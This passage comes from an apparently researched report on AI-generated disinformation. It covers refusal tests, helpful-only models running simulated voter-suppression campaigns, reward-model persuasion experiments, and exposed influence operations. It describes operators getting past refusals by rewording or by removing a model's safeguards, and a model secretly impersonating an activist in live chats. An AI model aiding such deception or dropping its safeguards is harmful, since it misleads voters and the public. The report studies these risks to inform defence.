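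The study also didn't test the same model with its safeguards in place. That version might have scored 20% or 75%, so removing the safeguards could have had a large or small effect.

### Results for newer models

Some companies' safeguards have become much stronger, at least for requests that clearly break their rules. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones, such as for ordinary campaign material. The legitimate requests are important because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations that imitated the steps of an influence operation, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%.

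Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released in September, gives similar results. The model declined 99.67% of the harmful election requests, refused none of the legitimate ones and responded appropriately in 90% of the longer conversations. In one conversation, a user repeatedly asked for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining, but its replies described how to put such a list together, which a simple count of refusals would not show.

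Other tests have found much lower refusal rates in the same family of models. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), researchers asked ten models to write posts supporting 540 fabricated claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times and Claude Opus 5 three times. The other eight models, including GPT-5.5, never refused. Yet both Claude models had declined every harmful request in Anthropic's single-message election test. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's requests broke specific election rules, while a made-up claim on another subject may break none. A high refusal rate on election requests therefore doesn't show that a model will refuse to write falsehoods in general.

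Results also depend on how testers phrase their requests. *When Agents Persuade* found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 refused its request for propaganda, while GPT-4o complied. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with about half of the requests in AI-TRAITS. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested biology requests, one model's refusal rate ranged from 0% to 86.7% depending on the framing. Disinformation requests may be more or less sensitive to framing than biology ones, but a ranking of models based on a single framing is unreliable.

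NewsGuard's widely quoted *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026 and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. This figure does not measure only whether chatbots refuse to write disinformation, because the audit includes innocent and leading questions as well as requests from testers posing as propagandists, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. A chatbot that gives a curious user a wrong answer has made a factual mistake, which stronger refusal training would not necessarily prevent.

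A disinformation operator needs only one willing model that writes well enough, so the most compliant of the capable models matters more than the average one. On the available evidence, someone who wanted false articles or posts could find an ordinary model to write them without having to specialise it. Astroturfing is probably easier still, since the four small models Olejnik tested never refused to argue a political opinion.

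### What a targeted evaluation would add

A refusal test measures whether a model will write a text, but not whether anyone would read it or be persuaded by it, or whether a hired writer would have done better. Leite and colleagues found that personalised texts used an average of 4.28 different persuasion techniques, compared with 3.01 in texts with no target reader, but they didn't test the texts on readers. Readers may find a text with more techniques less convincing, especially if it sounds like propaganda.

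Defenders also learn almost nothing from a refusal test about what a copy of the model will do once someone has removed its safeguards. Two models that both refuse every request may differ greatly in how useful they would be for writing disinformation without those safeguards.

Anthropic tested for this difference with "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests. Each model had to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms, where it could create accounts, publish posts and track the response. The simulation also banned accounts and limited activity, to test whether the model could adapt. One scenario involved discouraging people from voting for a candidate, and the other inflaming social divisions. Each model attempted each scenario eight times at the highest difficulty, and the table gives its median score out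 of 32.

| Helpful-only version | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The fully trained versions refused these tasks, so a refusal test would have shown no important difference between the four models. Without their usual refusals, the models differed by up to 11 points.

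The scores don't show that Mythos 5.1 could run a successful campaign against real people. Claude played the social media users, and a model may be easier or harder to manipulate than a person. Mythos 5.1 also scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish well between very capable models. Anthropic therefore called the result inconclusive when it assessed the model against its own risk threshold for manipulation.

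Outsiders can't download any of these Claude models, so the immediate risk is smaller than it appears from the scores. Similar scores would be more worrying for an open-weight model, because anyone could make an equivalent of the helpful-only version.

Anthropic's experiment gives some support to general safety research, because the helpful-only models were general models with weaker refusals and no special training in propaganda. It doesn't show how much such training would add. To find out, researchers could give the same tasks to an open-weight model, a copy without safeguards, and a second such copy fine-tuned for propaganda. The difference between the first two would show what refusals prevent, and the difference between the last two would show what specialisation adds. Testing human propagandists with and without each model would show whether any of the models saved them work. Researchers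 could then also measure the share of text that is usable, which is p in the labour-cost calculation by Goldstein and colleagues. A compliance rate isn't a substitute for p, because a text with no refusal or warning may still be useless to a propagandist.

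## Experiments on whether readers are persuaded

A model that complies with every request is of little use to a propagandist if its text has no effect on readers. Researchers have measured whether readers find a text credible, whether they fail to notice that a machine wrote it, and whether they change their minds. The first two outcomes do not establish the third, because someone could read a post against the bypass, assume that a neighbour wrote it, find it sensible and still want the bypass. The ratings of Grover's articles described earlier measured only credibility.

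Knowing that a machine wrote a text doesn't necessarily make it less persuasive either. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, with labels attributing them to an AI or to a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels didn't affect how much the messages changed their views. So making a fine-tuned model's posts harder to identify as machine-written doesn't necessarily make them more persuasive. The labels didn't mention a foreign government or a hired firm, though, and readers might care more about that.

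### News and tweets from early models

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, ran three experiments on news stories written by GPT-2. In the first stage, run in July 2019, groups of 125 people read either a *New York Times* story about North Korea or one of three GPT-2 versions, according to the methods appendix. The other experiments examined how partisanship and model size affected credibility.

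*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reviews research in which readers were largely unable to tell which stories GPT-2 had written. They rated its stories at least as credible as human-written ones, but reading the stories did little to change their views on foreign policy.

The groups in the first stage were too small to show that GPT-2 was exactly as credible as the newspaper. If about half of each group believed a story, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 12 percentage points between two groups of 125 (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 125) ≈ 0.12).

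In an article for Brookings, Kreps and McCain wrote that readers could spot factual and grammatical errors in GPT-2's text and still conclude that the stories were authentic. They also pointed out that the goal of misinformation may be to deepen attitudes people already hold rather than to change minds. In their account, this is what the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, was trying to do when it spread misinformation during the 2016 US election. An experiment that measures only changes of opinion could miss this effect.

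Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, tested tweets instead of news. They showed 697 people a selection from 220 tweets on 11 subjects, such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. GPT-3 wrote half of the tweets and Twitter users wrote the other half, and half of each set were false. Participants judged whether each tweet was true and whether a person had written it.

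Participants correctly rejected 92% of the false tweets by people and 89% of those by GPT-3. This small difference is the only support for the title's claim that GPT-3 disinforms better than humans. GPT-3 had a bigger advantage with accurate tweets, which participants recognised as true 84% of the time, compared with 72% for people's tweets. Participants were no better than guessing at telling GPT-3's tweets from people's, since they attributed about 63% of each to people.

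The study tested whether readers could recognise false tweets, not whether the tweets changed their attitudes. Anyone who already knew that the Earth is round could reject a flat-Earth tweet, however well GPT-3 had written it. The result might have been different for a new rumour about a local official.

### GPT-3 compared with real propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, measured whether readers agreed with a propagandist's claim after reading about it. They took six short articles from covert campaigns probably aligned with Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each of the same topics. One article argued that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Another claimed that Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for the border wall between the United States and Mexico.

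In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person first said whether they agreed with the claims on four of the topics without reading anything about them, which provided the comparison group. They then read an article on each of the other two topics and answered the same question.

| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
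| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, after a fluent English speaker improved its instructions | 46.4% |
| The best of those improved articles on each topic | 52.7% |

Articles that GPT-3 wrote, with no human selection, raised readers' agreement by 19.1 points, about 83% of the 23-point effect of the real propaganda. Without the two articles that missed the point, the difference in effect between GPT-3's articles and the real propaganda was small enough to be due to chance.

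The 52.7% figure is probably inflated by chance, because the researchers chose the best article on each topic by how respondents had reacted to it. The original propaganda had only one article per topic, so its figure was not inflated in this way. A propagandist would also have to test articles on readers before knowing which was best.

The experiment also gives a rough value for p, the share of usable text in the labour-cost calculation in the first section. Sixteen of GPT-3's 18 articles made the intended point, so p was about 0.89 by that standard. A propagandist would save time by using GPT-3 if they could review nine articles in less time than it takes to write eight.

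Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have favoured GPT-3, because they gave it what they believed was the main point of each original article and then asked respondents about that point. They therefore also asked about credibility and style, and GPT-3 did at least as well as the propagandists. 38.7% of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy, fewer than agreed with its claims, so some readers must have agreed with claims in an article they didn't find trustworthy.

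The effects here are far larger than the tiny ones Kreps and colleagues found, and much of the difference may come from what each team asked. Someone can come to believe that drone strikes mostly hit civilians and still support the policy. Most respondents had probably never thought about some of the claims in the propaganda, and they answered straight after reading an article that supported those claims. Neither experiment included a model specialised for propaganda, so neither shows what specialising would add.

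### Training models to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), came closest to testing this. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to win them over to a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as

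effect = average agreement after a persuasive conversation − average agreement in the control group

The researchers tried two ways of specialising a model. First, they fine-tuned it on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment so that it would imitate them. Second, they trained a separate "reward model" on more than 56,000 other conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the main model wrote several replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

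Fine-tuning added only 0.26 points to the effect of two open-weight Llama models, which could easily be chance. The reward model helped much more. In the table, the first column of figures shows the effect without each change, and the second shows how much the change added.

| Change | Effect without it | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing open-weight models' replies with a reward model | 7.3 | 2.32 |
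| Choosing companies' own models' replies with a reward model | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.43 |

The figure for computing power is a projection from models of different sizes. Among open-weight models given the same chat training, the estimate was slightly higher, at 1.83 points, which matches the figure of about 1.8 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. On either estimate, the reward model helped the open-weight models about as much as 20 to 30 times more computing power would have.

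In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This gain makes a small private model more useful to a propagandist.

But general models were also improving. In a direct comparison, OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a bigger gain than the reward model gave the Llama models. OpenAI had changed only the later stages of training and, as far as is publicly known, had not been trying to make the model more persuasive. An operator could have gained more by switching to the newer assistant than by building a reward model, if the assistant didn't refuse. Prompting a model to use facts and evidence worked about as well as the reward model and required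 no training. But the two methods can be combined, so a specialised system could still be more persuasive than a well-prompted general one.

In experiments by Dawkins and colleagues, fine-tuning on ordinary tweets made posts much harder to detect, but here, fine-tuning on persuasive conversations didn't make models more persuasive. A model adapted to evade detectors therefore isn't necessarily unusually good at changing minds. The method that did increase persuasiveness left the main model's weights unchanged, so inspecting that model would reveal nothing unusual.

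Personalisation added less than a point whichever method the researchers used. This suggests that the personalised texts in AI-TRAITS may not have been much more convincing than the others, even though they used more persuasion techniques. Some strategies from psychology, such as appealing to a person's moral values, were less effective than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

### What happened to accuracy

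The researchers used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The changes that made the tested models more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

The reward model reduced the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. Asking for facts reduced accuracy more. With that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer GPT-4o was also about 12.5 points less accurate than the older one. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.9 points without affecting persuasion.

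Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalisation would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for an average condition in their experiments. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, about seven of them (30%) inaccurate, while the average condition made 5.6, about one of them (16%) inaccurate.

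False claims don't seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, its accuracy fell by another 2.5 points but it became no more persuasive. More likely, models persuade people by making many claims, and making so many leads to more mistakes. If so, a propagandist could train a model only to persuade and get disinformation as a side effect. Better fact-checking inside the model would reduce the false claims but might leave it just as persuasive.

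### General models against skilled people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, showed how persuasive general models can be without persuasion training. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with human persuaders or with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models were instructed to rely on information but had no reward model.

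The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and researched them in advance. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with people who had chatted about something other than politics, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm shifted it by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the models. In a test of persuading people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

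The models' advantage came mainly from speed and length. An AI reply averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the models write at roughly human length and speed, checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. A thirty-word astroturfing post is too short to have this advantage.

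Most of the effect also faded. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered. Among them, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A campaign in the last week before a vote would not need its effect to last longer than a month.

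In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading general models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive. These results make general models more worrying, but they weaken the case for treating specialised models separately, because a propagandist can already get most of the persuasive power from a general model.

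### Why conversations may be a poor guide to posts and news

Participants in the 2026 experiments on political opinions typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, whereas most social media users spend a few seconds on a stranger's post and never reply. In the 2025 experiments, the closest equivalent to a post or article was a 200-word message that participants could read but not answer. GPT-4o's message shifted opinion by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversations with the same models shifted it by 2.9 and 3.6 points more, respectively.

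Researchers disagree about how much conversation matters. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither interaction nor targeting persuaded people much more than a single generic message did. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that earlier studies with such results were smaller, and a small study can easily miss a difference of three points. Either way, reading one message had a clear effect on people who were paying attention.

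But the researchers didn't use the reward model to choose those 200-word messages, so its advantage over an ordinary model is known only for conversations, where it can choose a reply several times based on what the person has said. For a single post, it would choose only once, with no information about the reader's objections.

Most experiments also guarantee that participants see the message. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion relies on this "enforced exposure". Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. If a message has no effect on people who never receive it, then

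average shift in the target public = share who receive it × average shift among those who do

Suppose an operator wants to influence a public of 100,000 people and gets 1,000 of them to talk to a chatbot. If the chatbot shifts those 1,000 by an average of 7.3 points, the average shift across the whole public is 0.073 points. Adding the reward model would raise this to about 0.096, but the operator could achieve the same by getting 1,320 people to talk to the ordinary model. For many operations, recruiting a few hundred more people is probably easier than collecting tens of thousands of conversations to train on.

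The people in these experiments were unusual even among those who would read a political message. They had signed up for paid surveys. Goldstein and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes, and both of the large conversation studies screened out people who didn't engage with a short initial task. These exclusions make sense for measuring how a text affects someone who reads it, but they remove the distracted readers who make up much of a real audience. Participants in the 2025 experiments did continue for about seven exchanges, although they needed only two to get paid.

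Paid participants also usually see only one side of an argument. On a real platform, the next post may contradict it, or someone may reply that it is false. But a real propagandist also has advantages that the experiments leave out, since readers may see the same claim from many apparently unconnected people or from a friend. None of these experiments presented participants with a crowd of fake accounts, so they can't show whether a specialised generator would make such a crowd more convincing.

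### Whether training for persuasion creates a distinct risk

Training for persuasion added 2.3 points to a base of 7.3, an increase of almost a third. The gain was largest for open-weight models, which an operator can run without anyone watching. Tests of a released model's ordinary behaviour would miss this gain, which is a good reason to include persuasion training when evaluating an open-weight model, just as evaluators should test a copy without safeguards.

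The gain from choosing replies with a reward model is a weaker reason to create a separate field. It was about as large as the gain from a single instruction, and it shrank to 0.63 points on companies' own models, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave the reward model less to choose from. If open-weight models become similarly consistent, their gain may shrink too. Hackenburg and colleagues think their method understates what is possible, because the reward model could choose only among replies written under the same instruction. A better-funded team might get more from it, but the experiments don't show how much more.

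The data may pose the most distinctive risk. To train a reward model like this one, an operator needs a large number of conversations and measurements of how far each one changed someone's opinion. Clicks and shares are easier to collect, but people also click on things that annoy them. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the 2026 study, doesn't allow researchers to share most of their transcripts. Privacy is one reason, but Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that others could use transcripts with persuasion results attached to train persuasive models. This precaution is specific to persuasion, and it would still be useful if an operator wanted to train an ordinary model that anyone could download.

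## What exposed influence operations have used

In the best-documented influence operations, propagandists chose general language models rather than specialised ones. Some ran a downloaded model on their own machines, and others used ChatGPT or Claude.

### CopyCop's move to private models

CopyCop is a Russian network of websites that pose as local newspapers, fact-checkers and political parties. Some investigators also call it Storm-1516, while others use that name for the wider operation behind it. Insikt Group, the research team at the security company Recorded Future, reports on the network in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). The team thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, and from a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise.

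In 2024, when Insikt Group first described the network, its operators were using commercial AI tools to rewrite articles from real news outlets. In 2025 they created more than 300 new sites, including 94 aimed at the German election and at least 141 that posed as French media. They also began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

By then, according to Recorded Future, CopyCop's operators were running their own models instead of relying on Western companies. It names two versions of Meta's Llama 3 as the likely generators, each with 8 billion parameters and modified not to refuse requests. Other evidence also suggests that the operators used private models of some kind. A web address linked to Dougan hosted a login page for software used to chat with models on one's own servers, and the GRU reportedly helped to pay for such servers. One site also published an "exclusive" about Russian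 military plans that ended with a model's comments on its own rewrite. None of this identifies a particular model. Recorded Future's list of candidates also included an ordinary Llama 3.1, so CopyCop probably used a model with its safeguards removed, but this isn't certain.

The operators may not have needed a model without refusals. Most of their machine-written articles were slanted versions of real news, and the refusal tests described earlier suggest that many ordinary models would have written them. Using a model privately was probably more useful to the operators, since no company could cut them off.

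The network's main propaganda was a small number of fabricated stories, which people probably prepared, using forged documents, deepfake videos and interviews with supposed whistleblowers. The machine-written articles were a large volume of rewritten news, which made its sites look like working newspapers. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, Recorded Future found only six that had carried an original fabrication or been mentioned on social media.

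A good text detector might expose a site in a network like this by its rewritten news, before the operators used the site for a fabricated story. But Insikt Group didn't need one to find the American sites, because the operators had registered all 35 on the same day and most of them appeared to share a server.

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, measured how generative AI affected an earlier site with ties to the same Russian campaign by comparing articles from before and after the site adopted it. After the change, the site published more disinformation and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

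AI seems to have let these propagandists publish more without becoming less convincing, as Goldstein and colleagues' labour-cost calculation would predict. Some of the growth may have had other causes, such as more money or staff. The study compares AI with the same site's earlier methods, not a specialised model with a general one, so it can't show what specialising would add.

### Articles with the instructions left in

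*Propaganda Forensics*, published in August 2026, shows in more detail how CopyCop produced its French articles. Researchers from French public laboratories, Airbus and the newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France collected 2,646 articles from 84 of the network's sites and named the collection PROPAGIA. They compared it with 2,385 articles on similar subjects that journalists had written for the group over the same year. CopyCop had impersonated one of the group's papers, *Ouest-France*.

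The operators often failed to delete text that wasn't part of the article. The researchers used a language model to search for such text, and it flagged 238 articles, or 9% of the collection, across 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 of the articles, the leftover text was about the generator's task, such as a note that the original article didn't mention President Macron. In 81, mainly from one site, the text described the generator as an expert in some field. The remaining 42 contained stray English.

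The stray English is the weakest evidence, because one example is an invitation to subscribe by email, which ordinary blogging software could have added. The researchers also didn't check the flags against human judgements, so the totals are approximate. But it is hard to see why a human writer would have left comments about how well an article followed its instructions.

One article opened with a ten-point checklist of this kind. In summary, the operators told the model to rewrite an existing article in French, hide where the material came from, criticise the French and Ukrainian leadership, and present Vladimir Putin favourably. The article was about Jeffrey Epstein, so most of the political instructions were unrelated to the story.

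The checklist is evidence against a specialised model because it shows that the slant came from the operators' instructions. A model fine-tuned on pro-Russian news would hardly need a reminder to praise Putin. The checklist comes from only one article, but the comments in the other 114 suggest that the operators used similar instructions widely. If they did use a model without refusals, the lack of refusals was probably its only specialisation.

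The two collections differed in ways that fit these instructions. On average, 11% of the sentences in a PROPAGIA article contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the newspaper articles. The PROPAGIA articles were vaguer and more subjective. They were also more negative, increasingly so towards the end. One complained that Macron's government had ignored thefts of expensive bicycles and so made a bad economic situation worse.

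*Propaganda Forensics* acknowledges that these differences don't isolate the effect of AI, because the collections also differ in purpose and publisher. A human propagandist with the same instructions would probably leave out sources too.

The repetition in PROPAGIA is useful to investigators. Nearly 10% of its articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. CopyCop's operators reused text even though their language model could have written every article from scratch.

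### Detection by rewriting

The researchers also tried to identify the model that had written the articles. They didn't have its word probabilities, so they used RAIDAR, a method by Mao and colleagues that needs only the text. A language model rewrites a passage, and the researchers measure how much the passage changes. The method is based on the assumption that a model changes machine-written text less than human writing, because machine-written text is already close to what the model would produce.

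The measure is based on edit distance, the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

For example, turning "cost" into "coast" takes one insertion, and the longer word has five letters, so the similarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. An unchanged text scores 1.

Seven models each rewrote every article in both collections seven times, with a differently worded request each time, and the researchers averaged the scores. Three of the models were the Llama 3 versions that Insikt Group suspected. The other four were Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Zephyr, a model based on Mistral. If Llama 3 had written the PROPAGIA articles, the Llama models should have changed them less than they changed the newspaper articles.

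All three Llama models changed the PROPAGIA articles less than the newspaper articles. But so did Mistral and Zephyr, and the difference was largest for Mistral. Qwen showed no significant difference, and Gemma changed the PROPAGIA articles more.

This supports the theory that Llama 3 was involved, but it can't single out one model. Llama 3 and Mistral may write so similarly that each makes few changes to the other's text, or the operators may have used both. The rewriting models may also have responded to something other than authorship, such as the lack of quotations. This last possibility is hard to rule out because the difference between the collections, though clear, accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the articles' average scores.

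A useful control experiment would have Llama 3 and Mistral each rewrite the same newspaper articles, then test whether the method can identify which model wrote each version.

The method also couldn't determine whether the operators had removed the model's safeguards, because the ordinary Llama and the two versions without refusals all fitted the prediction. Each candidate model needed an average of 95.5 hours on a powerful graphics processor, so testing dozens would be expensive.

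Even a rough answer could help a defender, though. Puccetti and colleagues found that a defender's imitation needs the right base model, so narrowing the possibilities to Llama 3 and Mistral would show which imitations to build first.

### ChatGPT as an office tool

When operators use a commercial assistant, the company that runs it has a record of what they asked for. If they use a private model, investigators usually have to guess.

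OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed at English-language news sites. The Russian operators were behind the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to write campaign material. The reports gave investigators useful information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo's NPR article *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

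People wrote much of what the center published. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees did original research for it, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. But the operators did turn to ChatGPT for forgeries, including documents they passed off as leaks and the wording of audio recordings. In some cases the false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

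One of the operators' hoaxes hardly needed a language model. They claimed to have emailed schools in Peru from a fake education authority address, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. The Peruvian and Polish press ran stories about it, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published under those names in about a dozen outlets. They used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies.

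OpenAI rates the reach of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category 1, for material confined to one community on one platform, to Category 6. It put the Russian operation in Category 5, the first it had rated that high. It put the Iranian articles in Category 4 and the comments in Category 2.

The same Iranian group therefore did much better with articles than with comments, although it used the same assistant for both. The articles may have contained more human work, but they also had editors to publish them and sites with existing readers. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has seen this pattern across 30 operations. Those that get material into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. One outlet that published the Iranian articles had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though probably only a fraction of them read the articles.

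ChatGPT played an even smaller part in a case from August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts that linked to the institute's website. The articles on the site didn't come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, including an article on migration that the site credited to a professor of food science.

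OpenAI placed this operation at the lower end of Category 3. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations also calls its reach modest, and notes that the institute has disputed press coverage of the case. The operators could have asked ChatGPT for hundreds of original articles, but copied scholarship presumably suited them better because it contained real expertise, which fine-tuning a model on academic prose would not have given them.

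### Nine operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted over the previous months. The table shows how each operation divided the work between Claude and people, and its rating on the Breakout Scale.

| Operation | What Claude did | What people did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio campaign in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Chose the talking points and broadcast the material | 4 |
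| French advertising company with about 70 fake news sites | Wrote articles and rewrote real ones | Chose a slant to suit whoever was paying | 2 |
| Istanbul technology company's election platform for Malaysia | Helped build the software, rewrote news and drafted false dossiers | Supplied voter data and sold access | 2 |
| Four people producing material for Russian state media | Turned source material into articles and broadcast text | Chose, edited and published it | Not given |
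| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Wrote plans, manuals and posts in several languages | Supplied doctrine and official bulletins | 3 |
| Fake news supporting the Awami League in Bangladesh | Wrote at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Set up software that ran with little supervision | 3 |
| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Imitated a real activist and wrote propaganda | Reviewed and approved content | 2 |
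| Political posts in Kenya | Turned talking points into batches of 50 posts | Supplied the topics, messages and hashtags | 1 |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Wrote briefings, testimony for the UN and files on politicians | Supplied the doctrine and paid for a network of accounts | 3 |

In most of these cases, people decided what to say and Claude turned it into finished text. The Bangladesh operation came closest to being fully automatic. Anthropic can't say what proportion of the Russian outlets' output involved Claude, so it is unclear how much of it people wrote.

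Producing more text did not reliably bring more readers. The French company's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The campaign in the Central African Republic got the highest rating because it had an FM radio station. Anthropic concludes that operations reached their largest real audiences through state media.

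Several of these operators adapted Claude without changing its weights. The network linked to the Iranian opposition had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, imitate his style and hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know an AI was involved. Pagan and colleagues had found this method of imitation more dependable than fine-tuning. Other operators told Claude to avoid the usual signs of machine-written text.

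The Kenyan case illustrates how hard it is to stop astroturfing through model refusals. The operator asked for posts that looked like spontaneous public opinion on electricity prices and opposition politics, and used the same template to advertise shops.

Refusals had some effect on more extreme requests. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants. Such an accusation could have led security forces to act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In the Malaysian case, Claude objected that one document was material for political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder wording. OpenAI reports that its models refused another operation's requests to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident.

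A model with its safeguards removed would have complied with all of these requests. It would have given the operators some more help, particularly with accusations that could put a person in danger, but they did most of their work without one.

### Systems built for propaganda

None of these cases is known to have involved a model trained for propaganda. The leaked documents from GoLaxy, the Chinese company, are the most likely evidence of such a model.

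But documents of this kind can be misleading. The Istanbul company used Claude to develop its platform, which combined data on millions of voters with about a thousand fake accounts and a news site. Anthropic put the platform's reach in Category 2. The company's own documents advertised a "military-grade" system for political operations, and someone who read only that description might imagine a powerful secret model.

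The GoLaxy documents that Axios described could fit either a similar system built around an ordinary model or one built around a model trained on audience data. Investigators would need the model's weights, its training records or a large sample of its output to tell which it was.

Other operators also specialised the software around the model. The network linked to the Iranian opposition kept shared files of approved sources and banned words, which its AI agents used across sessions. The campaign linked to the United Arab Emirates loaded the same mission statement into hundreds of sessions. Such files can make a general assistant behave like one specialised for a particular client. Researchers who examined only the model's weights would find nothing unusual, but the company running the assistant could see the files.

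### Why the exposed cases may mislead

Exposed operations aren't a representative sample of influence operations. OpenAI can see how people use ChatGPT, but not what they do with Claude or with a model on their own machines. So a list of cases from AI companies will consist almost entirely of operations that used those companies' assistants, even if most propagandists prefer other models.

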